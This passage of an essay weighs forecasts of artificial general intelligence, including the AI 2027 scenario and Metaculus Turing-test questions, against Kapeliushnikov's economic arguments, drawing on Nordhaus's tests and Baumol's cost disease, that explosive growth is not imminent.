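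Other forecasts are less connected to the milestones. Quinn's *AI Superintelligence Could Be Just Two Years Away* describes the AI 2027 scenario, in which a team that included former OpenAI staff predicted superhuman AI by mid-2027. In the scenario, companies build AI that matches human experts at AI research, which then speeds up the development of better AI. In June 2026, *AI 2027 in 2026*, a review by the technology company Apolo, found that measurable progress was about a third behind the scenario, but that the scenario's predictions about autonomous agents and automated coding had been highly accurate.

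The forecasting site Metaculus has a question on Kurzweil's bet, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020). In one snapshot, 524 forecasters gave an 85 percent chance that an AI would pass by the deadline. For a longer, adversarial Turing test, the site's central estimate was April 2029, with a range from September 2026 to December 2033. Forecasters gave a 96 percent chance of human–machine parity in intelligence, but by the later date of 2040.

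These forecasts make 2027–2029 a reasonable guess for AGI, but not a near certainty. They may also influence one another, because the Metaculus question takes its deadline from Kurzweil and anyone who forecasts AGI is likely to know his date. Several forecasts near 2029 are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent estimates.

Progress in AI is more direct evidence. The same AI models now write prose, program computers and solve mathematical problems, a much broader advance than Korotayev expected when he spoke to IQ.HSE. Apolo quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who concluded from public information in May 2026 that there was at least a 60 percent chance that AI research would come to need no human involvement. Such progress makes an early date for AGI more plausible than it looked in 2018. It does not help confirm the hyperbola, because nobody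 has shown how to convert AI progress into a number of milestones.

### Kapeliushnikov's test

Rostislav Kapeliushnikov, a labour economist at HSE University, argues that if a singularity were near, economic data would already show signs of it. In *Artificial intelligence and the problem of singularity in economics* (2025), he concludes that explosive growth will not come soon, if it comes at all.

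Economists usually use "singularity" to mean growth that keeps accelerating. Some distinguish two types. In the first, the growth rate rises without limit but stays finite at every date. In the second, output becomes infinite in a finite time. Korotayev's hyperbola has the mathematical form of the second type, which Kapeliushnikov considers physically impossible because finite resources cannot produce infinite output. In practice, he asks whether growth could rise from 2–3 percent a year to 20–30 percent. At 2 percent a year, output doubles in about 35 years, and at 30 percent it would double in less than three.

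His historical comparison is the Industrial Revolution, when industry grew much faster than the rest of the economy before the effect on total output was noticeable. He sees no large sector growing that way today, and growth in rich countries has slowed over the past two decades. Korotayev's slowdown interpretation therefore fits these economies better than it fits AI.

He also relies on six tests that the economist William Nordhaus applied to American data. If explosive growth were approaching, one would expect:

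- an elasticity of substitution between labour and capital above 1, so that firms could easily replace workers with machines
- faster growth in total factor productivity, the output obtained from a given amount of labour and capital
- a rising share of capital in national income
- faster growth in the amount of capital relative to output
- a rising share of information capital, such as computers and software
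- official statistics that greatly understate productivity growth because they miss many digital services

Four of the tests were clearly negative and two were ambiguous or weakly positive. Even the positive ones suggested that explosive growth would not begin before the next century. But Nordhaus published these results in 2021, so they predate the AI models behind the recent forecasts.

Figures for a whole economy are also slow to reflect rapid growth in one part of it. If a sector that makes up 5 percent of the economy grows by 30 percent a year and everything else grows by 2 percent, the total grows by only 3.4 percent. Explosive growth could therefore begin in part of the economy before anyone could confidently identify it from the total.

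Such growth may also fail to spread because of what economists call Baumol's cost disease. When productivity rises quickly in one sector, its prices fall. If people do not buy enough extra to offset the lower prices, they spend a growing share of their income on slower sectors, such as care and teaching, which then increasingly determine the growth of the whole economy. If people instead switch readily to the cheaper goods, the fast sector's share grows and total growth speeds up, which Nordhaus calls "Baumol's euphoria".

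Kapeliushnikov's test is therefore stronger evidence against an economic explosion before 2030 than against AGI by that date. A company could build AGI years before other firms reorganised their work around it. He notes that electrification took about 70 years in developed countries. He also assumes for the sake of argument that someone will eventually build human-level AI, and leaves the timing to specialists in computing.

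His review includes a mechanism that could connect AGI to the old population curve. In Kremer's theory, population growth and technological progress sped each other up until birth rates fell. If AI systems could invent things as people do, companies could add inventors by building more computers, and growth could accelerate again. This mechanism is a better reason to associate AGI with hyperbolic growth than a match between dates, but it concerns what might happen after AGI arrives and provides no date for its arrival.

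Kapeliushnikov doubts that the effect would be strong enough, because new ideas are becoming harder to find. Rich countries have needed ever more researchers to keep technology advancing at the same pace. He also questions whether growth ever accelerated smoothly. Data on the distant past are so fragmentary that the smooth curve is largely interpolation, and he finds it more plausible that growth jumped during the agricultural and industrial revolutions and changed little in between. AGI could cause another such jump, and its arrival in 2028 would then not be evidence that growth had been following a hyperbola.
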